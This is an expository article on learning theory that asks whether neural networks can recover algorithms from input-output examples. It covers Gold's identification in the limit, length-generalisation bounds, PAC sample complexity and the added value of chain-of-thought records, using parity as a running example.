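# Whether a Neural Network Can Recover an Algorithm from Input-Output Examples

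## What does it mean to learn an algorithm from examples?

An algorithm is a finite list of steps that turns every valid input into the right output, such as the procedure for long addition or for sorting a spreadsheet column. People usually write algorithms by hand. The alternative is to have a computer system work out the procedure from inputs paired with their correct outputs, such as a few thousand sums with their answers. Since the mid-2010s, that system has mostly been a neural network, which is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers called weights. A training procedure adjusts the weights until the function's outputs match the examples.

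Algorithms are attractive because they come with guarantees. *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning* (Veličković and Blundell, 2021) describes these guarantees in terms of two conditions. The precondition states what the algorithm assumes about its input, for instance that it is a finite list of integers. The postcondition states what is then true of the output, in this case that it contains the same integers in ascending order. A good sorting algorithm meets its postcondition whether the list has five numbers or five million. A trained network works on the inputs somebody has tried, and often on some larger ones, but it has no guarantee for every length, or even for every input of one length.

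### Where the question came from

The question predates today's networks by half a century. Solomonoff (1964), in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, treated learning as extrapolating a long sequence of symbols. One of the models there gives a sequence a higher prior probability if short programs can produce it on a universal Turing machine, an idealised general-purpose computer. Around the same time, E. Mark Gold proposed a model called identification in the limit. The learner receives an unending stream of examples, revises its guess as they arrive, and succeeds if the guess eventually becomes right and stays right. Lange, Zeugmann and Zilles (2007), in *Learning Indexed Families of Recursive Languages from Positive Data*, call Gold's model a common root of many later lines of work on inductive inference, the study of systems that infer general rules from examples. In 1967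 Gold also proved that no learner can identify every computable function from input-output examples alone.

According to *Language Identification in the Limit* (Shafer, 2021), a set of Berkeley course notes, Gold's definition dates from 1964 and stayed popular until Leslie Valiant introduced a probabilistic alternative in the 1980s. Theory was well ahead of practice for most of this time. The survey *Inductive Inference* (1983) still described a complete and applicable theory as a distant goal.

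*Differentiable Exact Learning* (Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion, 2026) dates the earliest neural work in its history of the field to 1989, but the wave of work relevant here began in 2014. That year brought the Neural Turing Machine, a network attached to an external memory, and *Learning to Execute*, in which Zaremba and Sutskever (2014) trained a network to read short computer programs and predict what they print. Robinson (2020), in *Progress Extrapolating Algorithmic Learning to Arbitrary Sequence Lengths*, separates this line of work, in which networks learn from inputs and outputs, from a second that also gives the learner program traces, which are records of how the intended solution proceeds.

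Veličković and Blundell then gave one of the first definitions of a field they called neural algorithmic reasoning. They proposed training a network to imitate a known algorithm on clean synthetic inputs, for which correct answers are easy to generate, then freezing the trained part and attaching new input and output layers for messy data such as live traffic. Researchers still disagree about what the field includes. He, Nerem and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Requires a Clear Scope, Theoretical Foundations, and Empirical Rigor*, require some built-in bias towards algorithm-like computation, which excludes a generic network trained on an algorithmic task from answers alone.

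### Pairs, weights and training

An input-output pair consists of an input and its correct final answer, without the steps that lead to it. In a typical pair from Zaremba and Sutskever's addition task, the input is the text "print(398345+425098)" and the target is 823443. Their network received this text one character at a time and started with no information that "+" means addition or that 7 follows 6. They point out that consistently replacing each character with a different one would make the task no harder for the network, though the text would be gibberish to a human reader.

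Training on such pairs works by gradient descent. A network consists of layers, and a typical layer turns its input vector x into σ(Wx + b), where W is a matrix of weights, b is a vector of weights, and σ is a fixed nonlinear function applied to each entry. The weights start out random. The training program runs some inputs through the network and computes a loss, a number that measures how far the outputs are from the correct answers. It then uses calculus to find the direction in which a small change to each weight would lower the loss, nudges all the weights that way, and repeats, often millions of times. Training is called end-to-end when the loss depends only on the final answer.

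Zaremba and Sutskever's best result by this method was 99% accuracy on sums of two nine-digit numbers, with a network of about 2.5 million weights. But they had to arrange the training examples by difficulty, mixing easy and hard ones. They also scored each digit of the answer with the correct earlier digits supplied, which is easier than writing out the whole answer unaided.

Three kinds of network recur in this literature.

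- A recurrent network reads its input one symbol at a time and keeps a vector of numbers, the hidden state, as its memory. At each symbol it computes a new state from the old state and the symbol, using the same weights every time. It therefore accepts inputs of any length, but its memory does not grow with them. Zaremba and Sutskever used a variant called the LSTM, whose additional memory cells make it easier to hold information over long stretches.
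- A transformer, the design behind current language models, handles all positions of the input together. Each symbol gets its own vector. Attention layers mix information between positions, and they alternate with ordinary layers that process each position separately. In the standard design the number of layers stays the same however long the input is.
- A message-passing graph network takes a graph as input, that is, a set of nodes with edges between them, like towns and roads. Each node carries a vector. In each round every node collects messages from its neighbours, combines them by an operation such as a sum or a maximum, and updates its own vector. After k rounds a node can hold information from nodes up to k edges away, which suits tasks such as finding shortest paths.

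The choice of design and size determines which functions training can produce. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) defines an architecture as a set of networks that share a structure and differ only in their weights. The functions those networks compute form the hypothesis class, the set from which the learner can choose. A function in this class that gives the right answer on every training example is a consistent hypothesis. According to Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, a large network has astronomically many weight settings that fit the training data perfectly but give very different outputs on other inputs. Levine cites a result that a two-layer network with only 2n + d weights can fit any labelling of n points in d dimensions, even if the labels are pure noise. A perfect fit is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned the rule.

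The parity of a binary string, which is 1 if the string contains an odd number of 1s and 0 otherwise, is a useful small example. Suppose the training data consist of all seven strings of length 0 to 2, each paired with its parity. The empty string, 0, 00 and 11 have parity 0, and the strings 1, 01 and 10 have parity 1. Here are three rules that fit all seven pairs, with their answers on two longer strings.

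| Rule | The 7 strings of length 0 to 2 | 111 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity of the whole string | all correct | 1 | 1 |
| Parity of the first two bits only | all correct | 0 | 1 |
| Parity up to length 2, and 0 for anything longer | all correct | 0 | 0 |

The first rule gives a different output from the other two on 111, and the second gives a different output from the third on 100. The second and third rules are shortcuts because they give right answers on the training distribution without being the intended algorithm. Both are consistent with all seven pairs.

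When several hypotheses fit the data, a learner's inductive bias determines which one it prefers. The architecture, the optimiser (the particular version of gradient descent) and any penalty on large weights all contribute to this bias. Solomonoff stated his inductive bias explicitly, as a preference for short programs, but researchers mostly have to discover the bias of a network trained by gradient descent. A function is identifiable when the data, the hypothesis class and a stated rule of preference together exclude every other function. For example, the seven pairs identify parity if the class contains only machines that keep a single bit of memory and treat every position alike.

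Training drew on the strings of length 0 to 2, so these are in-distribution inputs, while 111 and 100 are out-of-distribution. Length generalisation is correct behaviour on inputs longer than any in training, and size generalisation is the equivalent for larger graphs. Robinson's experiments tested length generalisation by training on strings of 8 to 20 symbols and testing on strings of 900. Zaremba and Sutskever's nine-digit sums did not test it, because the test sums were new but of a length the network had trained on.

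### Function, algorithm and weights

"Recovering the algorithm" can mean three things of increasing strictness.

The weakest sense of learning an algorithm is recovering the function, meaning which output goes with which input. Many algorithms can compute the same function, such as parity. One reads the string from left to right and flips a single bit of memory at every 1. Another counts all the 1s and checks at the end whether the total is odd. A third splits the string in half, finds the parity of each half the same way, and compares the two. These algorithms always give the same answer, but they differ in how much memory they use and how much of the work can happen in parallel.

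The same thing happens in real networks. Levine describes a small transformer that was trained to add whole numbers and keep the remainder after division by p. It converged on a method built from waves, in which numbers behave like positions on a clock face. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), other training settings lead to other internal mechanisms for the same task, and several can coexist in one network. The paper argues that a single, more abstract description covers all of them. So whether two networks run "the same algorithm" depends partly on how detailed the description is.

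*Mathematical Informatics* (2026) finds that treating a network's matrices as its algorithm clashes with the ordinary notion of an algorithm. It instead proposes a size condition. For a chosen function f, a program P admits an f-succinct algorithm if P implements some algorithm A with size(A) ≤ f(size(P)). With a suitably demanding f, a network of a million weights that in effect flips one bit per symbol would pass, while a network whose shortest description is roughly its own list of weights would fail. It would make little sense to ask which algorithm the second network had learned.

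The strictest target is the weights themselves, but input-output behaviour almost never determines them. For example, a recurrent network can compute parity with a hidden state that is (1, 0) after an even number of 1s and (0, 1) after an odd number. Reading a 1 swaps the two entries, reading a 0 leaves them unchanged, and the answer is the second entry. Multiplying the starting state by 5 and dividing the final readout by 5 changes the weights but none of the answers. Papazov and colleagues give a general version for networks whose state follows h_t = A[x_t] h_{t−1}, with one matrix A[x] for each symbol x. For any invertible matrix R, replacing A[x] by R A[x] R⁻¹, the starting state h_0 by R h_0, and each readout matrix B[x] by B[x] R⁻¹ turns every h_t into R h_t, and the R cancels in the output. In exact arithmetic, infinitely many weight settings therefore behave identically. A real computer's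 number format allows only finitely many settings, but a large number of them are still equivalent.

How much the weights can vary without changing the function depends on the architecture. For one family of three-layer networks, *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) gives an efficient procedure for deciding whether two typical weight settings compute the same function. It also shows that the signs of the second layer's weights are enough to tell whether the function determines the weights.

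End-to-end training bears directly on only the first of these targets. The loss depends only on the network's answers to the training inputs, so two weight settings that give the same answers have the same loss, even if they compute those answers by different steps. If they also agree on every other input, the choice of algorithm affects only speed, memory and how well people can understand the network. Usually nobody knows whether they agree, so the algorithm matters a great deal, because knowing it is one of the few ways to predict what the network will do on untested inputs.

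### Average loss and worst-case loss

Even for the function alone there are two standards of success. András György and colleagues at Google DeepMind set them side by side (György, Lattimore and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Statistical Learning*). Write ℓ((x, y), θ) for the loss of a network with weights θ on input x when the correct answer is y. In the simplest case this is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. The statistical goal is to make the expected loss small over a distribution μ of examples:

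$$L_\mu(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mu}\,[\ell((x,y),\theta)]$$

Training cannot compute this average, so it minimises the average over the n training examples instead. For well-behaved losses and any weights fixed in advance, the gap between the two averages shrinks roughly as 1/√n. This is why statistical learning works well when a model is used on inputs from the same source as its training data.

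The exact goal replaces the average over inputs by the worst case:

$$L^*(\theta) = \sup_{x\in\mathcal{X}}\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu(\cdot\mid x)}\,[\ell((x,y),\theta)]$$

Here 𝒳 is the set of all valid inputs, and "sup" is in effect the largest value over that set. The remaining expectation covers tasks with several acceptable answers. When each input has a single right answer, as in parity, L* is 0 if the network is right on every input and 1 if it is wrong on any.

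The statistical goal is equivalent to exact learning if it has to hold for every input distribution at once, including distributions that an adversary picks after seeing the network. If the correct answers are fixed and the distribution ρ of inputs varies, the largest expected loss over all ρ equals L*(θ), the largest loss on any single input. No ρ gives more than L*, because an expected loss is a weighted average of the losses on single inputs, and an average cannot exceed the largest of them. Some ρ reaches L*, because a distribution can put all its weight on an input with the largest loss.

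Parity shows how much expected loss and worst-case loss can differ. Suppose 99% of inputs are strings of length 0 to 2, and the other 1% are longer strings of random bits. Both shortcuts are right on all the short strings and wrong on half of the long ones. Their expected loss is 0.005, which would look excellent on a benchmark, but their worst-case loss is 1, the maximum.

Angluin (1988) had already drawn this distinction in *Queries and Concept Learning*. Angluin defined exact identification for a learner that may ask a teacher questions such as "Is this the rule, and if not, where does it fail?" The learner must stop and name the target, and it gets one guess. Angluin contrasted this with Valiant's criterion, "probably approximately correct" identification, which requires that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learner's rule differ from the target only on inputs whose total probability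 is at most ε. György and colleagues also require exactness, but they study learners that get random examples instead of a teacher. They prove that for some very simple rules the number of examples needed grows exponentially with input length.

For many tasks, exactness is too much to ask. In image recognition, the data define what counts as correct, and György and colleagues accept that nobody can expect a system to generalise to arbitrary new inputs. Algorithmic tasks differ because the rules determine the right answer for every well-formed input, including those nobody has ever written down. The harder problem is checking exactness, because there are infinitely many binary strings. A single failure proves that L* is 1, but no number of passed tests proves that it is 0. After their addition networks, trained on step-by-step records, passed tests on numbers of up to 5,000 digits, Papazov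 and colleagues extracted a small discrete machine from each network and proved that machine correct.

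## Can a finite set of input-output pairs single out one function?

The parity shortcuts are possible because a finite set of input-output pairs never singles out one function. If a computable function fits the pairs, changing its output on one input outside the set gives another computable function that fits equally well. Choosing between them requires a restricted hypothesis class or a learner that prefers some functions to others, and theory going back to Gold works out which restrictions and preferences are enough.

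The theory assumes that the learner has unlimited computing time, that every answer in its data is correct, and that nothing is random. (Drawing the examples at random from a distribution raises separate questions.) Real training is also done by a computer program, but under worse conditions, so anything impossible under these assumptions is also impossible in real training.

### Identification in the limit

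In Gold's model, the learner knows in advance a class of functions that contains the target, f. It receives an unending stream of pairs (x₁, f(x₁)), (x₂, f(x₂)) and so on, in an order it cannot influence, and every valid input eventually appears. After each pair, it outputs a program as its hypothesis. It identifies f in the limit if, from some point on, it always outputs the same program and that program computes f. It identifies the class if it does this for every f in the class. According to *Learning Recursive Functions*, a survey by Zeugmann and Zilles (2007), the order of the data does not affect which classes a learner can identify. The inputs may as well be the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, since strings can be numbered.

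A finite set of pairs can be enough for the learner to settle on the right function, but the learner does not have to know when this has happened, and in general no procedure can decide whether it has. Gold also considered a stricter model in which the learner must announce its final answer, and even some very simple classes cannot be learned this way. Consider the functions that equal 0 on all but finitely many inputs, and suppose the target is 0 everywhere. Whenever the learner announces the zero function, some other function in the class agrees with every pair so far and equals 1 on a later input. If that function had been the target, the learner would have made the same announcement and been wrong.

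### Learning by working down a list

Gold's positive result covers any class of total functions (functions that give an answer on every input) that a program can list as f₀, f₁, f₂ and so on. The learner outputs the first function on the list that fits all the pairs so far. If the target first appears at position k, each of the k functions before it gives a wrong answer on at least one input. That input eventually appears in a pair, and the learner then discards the function for good. No pair contradicts f_k, so the learner reaches it after at most k changes of hypothesis and stays there.

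Suppose the list begins with the constant function 0, then the two parity shortcuts from the earlier table, then parity. The pair (1, 1) eliminates the constant function. The pair (111, 1) eliminates both shortcuts, so the learner selects parity.

This method, identification by enumeration, works for a very wide range of classes. For example, a program can list all the primitive recursive functions, which are those computable by programs in which each loop's number of repetitions is fixed before the loop starts. Almost every program people write computes one of these functions.

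The learner may have to discard a great many functions before it reaches the target. Zeugmann and Zilles describe an improvement by the Latvian computer scientists Jānis Bārzdiņš and Rūsiņš Freivalds for functions with answers 0 and 1. Their learner predicts each answer by a majority vote among the surviving candidates, so every wrong prediction eliminates at least half of them. With a million candidates, it makes fewer than 20 mistakes. This limits the number of mistakes, but not the number of examples needed to identify the target. If two candidates agree on the first billion inputs and differ on the next one, the learner can predict the first billion answers perfectly without learning which candidate is right. Similarly, a network may do well on every short string without having singled out the right function.

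### What no learner can do

Gold's negative result is that every learner fails to identify at least one total computable function.

Suppose the inputs arrive in the order 0, 1, 2 and so on, with answers of 0 or 1, and the adversary fixes the target a few answers at a time. At some stage it has fixed finitely many answers, and the learner's current hypothesis is a program p. The adversary could then answer 0 forever or 1 forever. Both continuations give total computable functions, so a learner that identifies the whole class must end up with a correct program for each. No program is correct for both, so the learner must eventually abandon p on at least one of them.

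The adversary runs the learner on longer and longer stretches of both continuations until the learner's hypothesis changes on one of them. It keeps that continuation's outputs up to that point and repeats the search from there. The resulting function is total, and it is computable because the adversary is a program. On this function the learner changes its hypothesis infinitely often. If a search never ended, the learner would keep hypothesis p on both continuations and so fail on at least one of them.

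Letting the learner choose its inputs does not help, as Papazov and colleagues point out, citing another theorem in Gold's 1967 paper. A learner that eventually receives every pair can imitate one that asks questions, because it can wait for each answer it needs. If a questioning learner could identify the whole class, a waiting learner could too, and none can. Bārzdiņš proved that the class cannot be identified even under a weaker goal, which lets the learner switch programs forever as long as all but finitely many of them compute the right function.

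The enumeration learner does not contradict this, because it would need a program that lists the total computable functions, and no such program exists. If a program listed them as f_0, f_1, f_2, …, then g(x) = f_x(x) + 1 would also be total and computable. But g differs from each f_n on the input n, so it would be missing from the list.

A program can easily list all programs, but many of them run forever on some inputs, and no general procedure can filter those out. Suppose an enumeration learner working through this list is testing a program on an input whose correct output it already has, and the program has been running for an hour. The learner may wait forever if it lets the program continue, but if it moves on, it may discard the right program for being slow.

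### Time limits, timings and trajectories

*Learning Algorithms in the Limit* (Papazov and Flammarion, 2025) shows that information about running time resolves this dilemma. Its setting is more general than Gold's. The target may have no answer on some inputs, which then never appear in the data. The inputs may also come from a restricted set, and the learner then only has to be right on that set.

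Papazov and Flammarion's first result uses only input-output pairs. Given a formula for running time with one free constant, such as nᶜ steps on an input of length n, a single learner can identify every function that some Turing machine computes within that time for some c, without knowing c. The learner lists combinations of a machine and a time allowance, runs each machine only for as long as its allowance permits, and rejects the combination if the answer is wrong or late. Every test now ends, so enumeration works again. The same reasoning covers functions that take exponential time. To extend the result from Turing machines to every physically possible computer, they assume the common conjecture that a Turing machine can simulate any such computer with a limited slowdown.

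This learner is a proof device that nobody could run at scale. With three tape symbols, a machine with n states has (9n)³ⁿ possible instruction tables, which is about 34 million for n = 2 and about 6 × 10²⁴ for n = 5.

When no formula bounds the running time in advance, a rough timing of each example can be used instead. Papazov and Flammarion picture a robot that types x into a terminal and counts the seconds until f(x) appears. The count only has to bound the number of steps up to a constant factor, which the learner need not know. With such timings, one learner can identify every computable function, including functions that give no answer on some inputs. Adding these timings to the data is therefore enough to avoid Gold's impossibility result.

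Besides timing, a policy trajectory records what a machine reads, what it writes and which way it moves at every step, but not its internal state. Papazov and colleagues trained their addition networks on records of this kind. Identifying a machine from its trajectories reduces to the much easier problem of identifying a finite-state transducer, a device with a fixed amount of memory that reads a string and emits one output per symbol. A Turing machine's control unit is such a device, because it is a finite table that takes the current state and the scanned symbol and gives the next state, the symbol to write and the direction to move. Each trajectory is an input-output pair for this transducer, with the scanned symbols as input and the writes and moves as output. Every transducer produces an output for every input, and a program can list all transducers, so the enumeration learner can identify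 a table that reproduces the machine's behaviour.

### Decisive sets of examples

None of these theorems bounds how much data the learner needs. Theorists study that question using characteristic sets. A characteristic set for a machine, relative to a particular learner, is a finite set of inputs such that whenever the learner's data include them, its hypothesis is correct, whatever other examples it sees. In 1978 Gold showed that finite-state transducers have characteristic sets whose total length is polynomial in the number of states, provided every input string is allowed.

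Papazov and Flammarion prove that, for Turing machines, no learner has characteristic sets whose total length is bounded by a computable function of the machine. This holds even if the learner receives full trajectories and the machines all run in linear time.

Their proof uses the halting problem, the undecidable question of whether a program P ever stops. In a simplified version, two machines each simulate P for a number of steps that grows with the length of their input. One machine always answers 0, while the other answers 1 if P has stopped by then and 0 otherwise. If P stops after a billion steps, the machines behave identically, trajectories included, on every input too short to reach that point, so the characteristic set of at least one of them must contain a longer input. A computable limit on the length of these sets would therefore show how long to run P before concluding that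 it never stops, which would solve the halting problem.

In this example, a single input singles out the function if it is long enough. The theorem restricts the total length of the examples needed but does not determine how many are needed. Papazov and Flammarion concede that the number of examples might be a better measure of efficiency.

Whether an algorithm can be recovered also depends on which machine demonstrates it. For every total computable function, some Turing machine computes it in a way that a fast algorithm can recover from a polynomial number of trajectories. The fast algorithm builds a tree of all observed sequences, then repeatedly merges the two states whose recorded futures overlap most without contradicting each other. This greedy strategy provably fails on some other machines.

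### How long must the training strings be?

Suppose the training set contains every string up to length N, each with its correct answer. How large must N be for length generalisation? Chen, Ma and Li (2025), in *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization*, answer this for yes-or-no functions on binary strings. They define a function's complexity as the size of its smallest description in some chosen format, and their learner outputs the least complex hypothesis consistent with the data. This is the enumeration learner with its list sorted by complexity. When complexity means program length, it comes close to Solomonoff's preference for short programs.

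The key quantity is the length complexity N(c), the shortest length at which all functions of complexity at most c come apart:

$$N(c) = \min\{\,n : \text{any two different functions of complexity} \le c \text{ differ on some string of length} \le n\,\}$$

Chen and colleagues prove that no learner can guarantee success on all functions of complexity up to c with strings shorter than N(c), and that a learner that picks the simplest function consistent with its training set never needs longer ones. For any length N below N(c), there are two different functions of complexity up to c that agree on every string up to length N. They produce identical training sets, so any learner gives the same output for both and is wrong about at least one. If the training set includes every string up to length N(c), any two different functions of complexity up to c differ on some training string. The simplest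 consistent function is no more complex than the target, because the target is itself consistent. It must therefore be the target, since any other function that simple would disagree with the training set.

A finite automaton reads a string from left to right while moving among a fixed set of states, and its answer depends only on the state it ends in. If an automaton is known to have at most c states, its answers on all strings of length up to 2c − 2 determine its answers on every string.

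This number comes from taking the 2c states of two c-state automata together and grouping the states that no test string has yet distinguished. The empty string splits them into two groups, accepting and rejecting. Each increase in string length either splits at least one group or changes nothing, and once an increase changes nothing, no longer string will split a group. There can be at most 2c groups, so the splitting ends by length 2c − 2.

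### Parity from seven pairs

Parity needs two states, one for "an even number of 1s so far" and one for "an odd number". With c = 2 the formula gives 2 × 2 − 2 = 2, so the seven pairs in the earlier table, which cover the strings of length 0 to 2, are enough.

The shortcuts need more memory than parity does. An automaton for "parity of the first two bits only" has to track position as well as parity, so it needs five states: one for having read nothing, two for having read one bit (a 0 or a 1), and two for the parity of the first two bits once it has read both. An automaton for "parity up to length 2, and 0 for anything longer" also needs five: nothing read, a single 0, a single 1, exactly two bits with odd parity, and one state shared by all strings after which the answer stays 0. A learner that prefers fewer states therefore chooses parity without ever receiving a string of length 3.

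The seven pairs single out one function only because of the preference. Without it, and with every finite automaton allowed, they rule out very little. For each of the 256 ways of answering the eight strings of length 3, some automaton fits the seven pairs and gives exactly those answers. Longer strings add possibilities without limit.

The preference can also be wrong. Suppose the true rule were parity up to length 2 and 0 afterwards. The same seven pairs fit both this rule and parity, so the learner could not tell from them which was true. It would still choose parity and be wrong on half of all strings of length 3. The formula requires all strings up to length 8, or 511 pairs, to guarantee success on every target with up to five states.

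### When nobody can compute the length

For some classes, N(c) is finite for every c, but no program can compute a bound on it. One example is the class of context-free grammars, which are sets of rewriting rules that can describe nested structures such as balanced brackets. A program can list these grammars and check whether a given string obeys a given grammar, so the enumeration learner identifies each one in the limit. Chen and colleagues prove that the length complexity of context-free grammars grows faster than any computable function.

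This follows from the more general result that a class has a computable length bound exactly when some algorithm can decide whether two descriptions define the same function. Given a bound, two descriptions are equivalent if they agree on every string up to that length, which can be checked directly. Conversely, given an algorithm for equivalence, one can check every pair of the finitely many descriptions of complexity at most c and search for a string that separates each inequivalent pair. The length of the longest string found is the bound. No algorithm decides equivalence for context-free grammars, so they have no computable bound.

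Chen and colleagues then study two restricted versions of C-RASP, a small programming language built to match transformers. Its programs count symbols in the string so far and compare weighted sums of the counts.

- In a one-layer version, a program accepts a string of length n if a × (number of 1s) − b × n − d > 0, where a, b and d are whole numbers between −T and T and a is positive. With a = 2, b = 1 and d = 0, for example, it accepts strings in which more than half the bits are 1s. Training strings of length proportional to T² suffice.
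- In a two-layer version, K counters each check, at every position, whether the share of 1s so far exceeds some threshold. The second layer compares a weighted sum of how often each check succeeded with a final threshold. The sufficient length is at most about T raised to a multiple of K. The three researchers suspect that for small K the true requirement grows at least as fast as Tᴷ, which is already 100,000 for T = 10 and K = 5.

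Earlier work left open what happens for unrestricted programs. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) proves that no computable length generalization bound exists for C-RASP programs with two or more layers. For any polynomial equation, the proof constructs a C-RASP program that accepts only strings whose symbol counts solve the equation, so the program accepts some string exactly when the equation has a solution in non-negative whole numbers. No algorithm can decide this for every equation, so none can decide whether two C-RASP programs are equivalent.

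The negative result applies to transformers whose attention calculations become more precise as the input gets longer. Real hardware works at a fixed precision, and for fixed-precision transformers Yang and colleagues find a computable bound that is exponential in the size of the program. They also prove that in the worst case the training set must contain at least one string of exponential length. A short program can require a long string because, for example, the rule "accept if the string contains at least k copies of the letter a" takes about log k digits to write down, but only a string with exactly k copies distinguishes it from the rule with k + 1. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) leaves open whether some natural class between fixed-precision transformers and full C-RASP has usable bounds.

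### Does Gold's theorem make end-to-end training hopeless?

Papazov and colleagues cite Gold's theorem when they argue for trajectories. They write that learning from pairs, or from rewards for correct outputs, "cannot identify every recursive function in general". As worded, this is right. Gold did not prove that pairs are insufficient for addition or multiplication, though a reader could easily conclude that he did, because Papazov and colleagues train on both tasks.

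By the theorem, no learner can identify every total computable function. For any single function f, though, a learner can succeed trivially by ignoring the data and always outputting a program for f. *Computable Countermarkets and the Limits of Universal Trading* (2026) gives a parallel from finance. For every fixed program that predicts the market's next move, there is a computable price record on which it is wrong at every date, though a different program could predict that record perfectly.

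Zeugmann and Zilles point out that no program can produce, for every learner, a total function on which that learner fails. A program can list learners so that every identifiable class is identified by at least one of them. Suppose another program could produce such a function for each learner on the list. Those functions would form a listable class, so some learner on the list would identify all of them, including the one on which it supposedly fails. The adversary argument avoids this contradiction because its search may go on forever, and no procedure can always tell whether it will.

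Addition, multiplication, sorting and shortest paths all have polynomial-time algorithms, so by Papazov and Flammarion's theorem a single learner identifies all of them from input-output pairs alone. Gold's theorem does exclude a method that identifies every total computable function. A training scheme that switches to a larger network and trains longer whenever the current one fails is still a program, so it fails to identify some total computable function.

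Gold's impossibility result applies even less to a network of fixed size. As Papazov and Flammarion note, a recurrent network that stores its numbers at fixed precision is a finite-state device, so the 2c − 2 bound applies to its yes-or-no answers. But a hidden state of ten 32-bit numbers can take up to 2³²⁰ values, and with c that large, the bound requires every string up to a length of about 4 × 10⁹⁶. If the target is parity and the learner prefers hypotheses with fewer states, the required length falls to 2. None of these theorems shows that gradient descent has that preference.

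## How many random examples are needed, with and without the intermediate steps?

The bound of 2c − 2 on string length assumes that the training set contains every string up to that length. Most training sets are random samples, and an unlucky sample can miss the inputs that matter. Valiant's "probably approximately correct" criterion allows for this by permitting an error of up to ε and a failure probability of up to δ. The sample complexity is the smallest number of examples that guarantees meeting this criterion.

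### Eliminating the wrong rules

Suppose the hypothesis class H is finite and contains the target. Each of the m examples is an input drawn independently from a distribution D, together with its correct answer, and the learner returns any rule that fits all of them. It can fail only if some rule with an error above ε happens to be right on every example. Such a rule is right on one random example with probability at most 1 − ε, so it survives all m with probability at most (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−εm). There are at most |H| such rules, so the chance that any of them survives is at most |H|e^(−εm). This is no more than δ when

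$$m \ \ge\ \frac{\ln|H| + \ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}.$$

For the 2²⁰ rules that have a 20-bit description, about a million, ln|H| is 13.86. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, ln(1/δ) is 3.00, so about 1,690 examples are enough. Doubling the number of rules adds only 69 examples, while dividing the permitted error by ten multiplies the total by ten.

The bound holds for every distribution, so it is often pessimistic. Suppose each of the 2²⁰ rules gives the parity of its own chosen subset of 20 bits. Any two of these rules disagree on half of all strings, so a wrong rule matches the target on m uniformly random examples with probability 2⁻ᵐ, and 25 examples are enough to identify the target with 95% confidence. Far more examples are needed to rule out a rule that differs from the target on only one of the 2²⁰ strings. A learner would need about three million random examples for a 95% chance of seeing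 that string. The rule is almost perfect by Valiant's criterion, but its worst-case loss is 1.

The difference between the two standards explains an apparent contradiction with the previous section. There are about 6 × 10²⁴ Turing machines with five states and three tape symbols, so the formula gives about 6,000 examples for any function that one of them computes, even if the machine runs for a billion steps. Papazov and Flammarion proved that no computable bound exists on the length of the examples that identify a Turing machine. Their learner has to be right on every input, whereas 6,000 random examples only make errors rare under D. In *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought*, Joshi, Vardi and colleagues (2025) make the general point that the number of examples can grow with a program's length rather than its running time. They add that finding a short program with small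 error is uncomputable.

### Infinite classes and VC dimension

The formula is useless if |H| is infinite, but a bound is still possible if each rule has a binary description, no description is the beginning of another, and the learner returns the consistent rule with the shortest description. *CoT Information* (Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty, 2025) shows that the length of the target's description then replaces ln|H|. A target with a 20-bit description still needs about 1,690 examples in an infinite class. This learner is the random-sample counterpart of Chen and colleagues' learner, which also picks the simplest consistent hypothesis.

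Without such a preference, the usual measure of a class of yes-or-no rules is its VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. It is the largest number d for which the rules in the class can give some set of d inputs all 2ᵈ possible combinations of answers. For example, the rules "answer yes if x is at least t", with one rule for every real number t, have a VC dimension of 1 even though there are infinitely many of them. A single input can get either answer, but two inputs cannot get every combination, because no threshold accepts the smaller and rejects the larger.

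The number of examples needed depends less on how many rules a class contains than on how many answer patterns those rules can produce on the sample. There are 2ᵐ possible patterns on m inputs, but a class of VC dimension d produces at most (em/d)ᵈ of them once m is at least d. For d = 10 and m = 1,000, that is at most about 2 × 10²⁴ patterns out of roughly 10³⁰¹. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran, 2026) gives the standard result that the sample complexity is (d + ln(1/δ))/ε up to a constant factor, and that a class is learnable in this sense exactly when d is finite.

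The class of all finite automata has infinite VC dimension, because for any finite set of strings and any answers to them, some automaton gives those answers. So no sample size works for every target and every distribution. Limiting the number of states makes the class finite, so the first formula applies.

### Inputs that the sample never contains

These guarantees cover only inputs from D. Suppose every training string has an even length. The rules "the number of 1s is odd" and "the number of 0s is odd" agree on all such strings, because the two numbers are both odd or both even, but they disagree on every string of odd length.

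If the first rule is the target, the second has an error of 0 under D, so it agrees with all m examples with probability (1 − 0)ᵐ = 1. No number of examples from D would separate the two rules, and neither would a test on fresh inputs from D. Preferring the simpler rule does not help either, because each needs an automaton with two states. Chen and colleagues' guarantee avoids the problem by requiring the training set to include the strings 0 and 1.

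A few odd-length strings would be enough to distinguish the two rules. If they made up 1% of the inputs, a sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance of containing at least one. A larger sample would not help if it came from a distribution without odd-length strings.

### What the intermediate steps add

Now suppose that each example also records the steps that led to the answer. Machine learning researchers often call this record a chain of thought, or CoT. The learner still has to get only the answers right, but it can reject any rule whose steps differ from the record.

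A wrong rule often gives the right answer through the wrong intermediate steps. For example, an automaton may enter one rejecting state where the target enters another. Both machines still reject many of the same strings, so their input-output pairs for those strings match, but a record of the states visited would reveal the difference.

Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty measure this effect with a quantity they call CoT information. For each rule h whose answers are wrong on more than a fraction ε of inputs, take the probability that h matches the target on both the answer and the whole record. The CoT information depends on the rule that is hardest to catch:

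$$I(\varepsilon) = \min_{h:\ \text{answer error} > \varepsilon}\ -\ln \Pr_{x\sim D}\,[\,h \text{ and the target agree on answer and record}\,].$$

The derivation then goes as before. A rule with an answer error above ε survives one example with probability at most e^(−I(ε)), and m examples with probability at most e^(−m·I(ε)). Adding up over the class gives

$$m \ \ge\ \frac{\ln|H| + \ln(1/\delta)}{I(\varepsilon)}.$$

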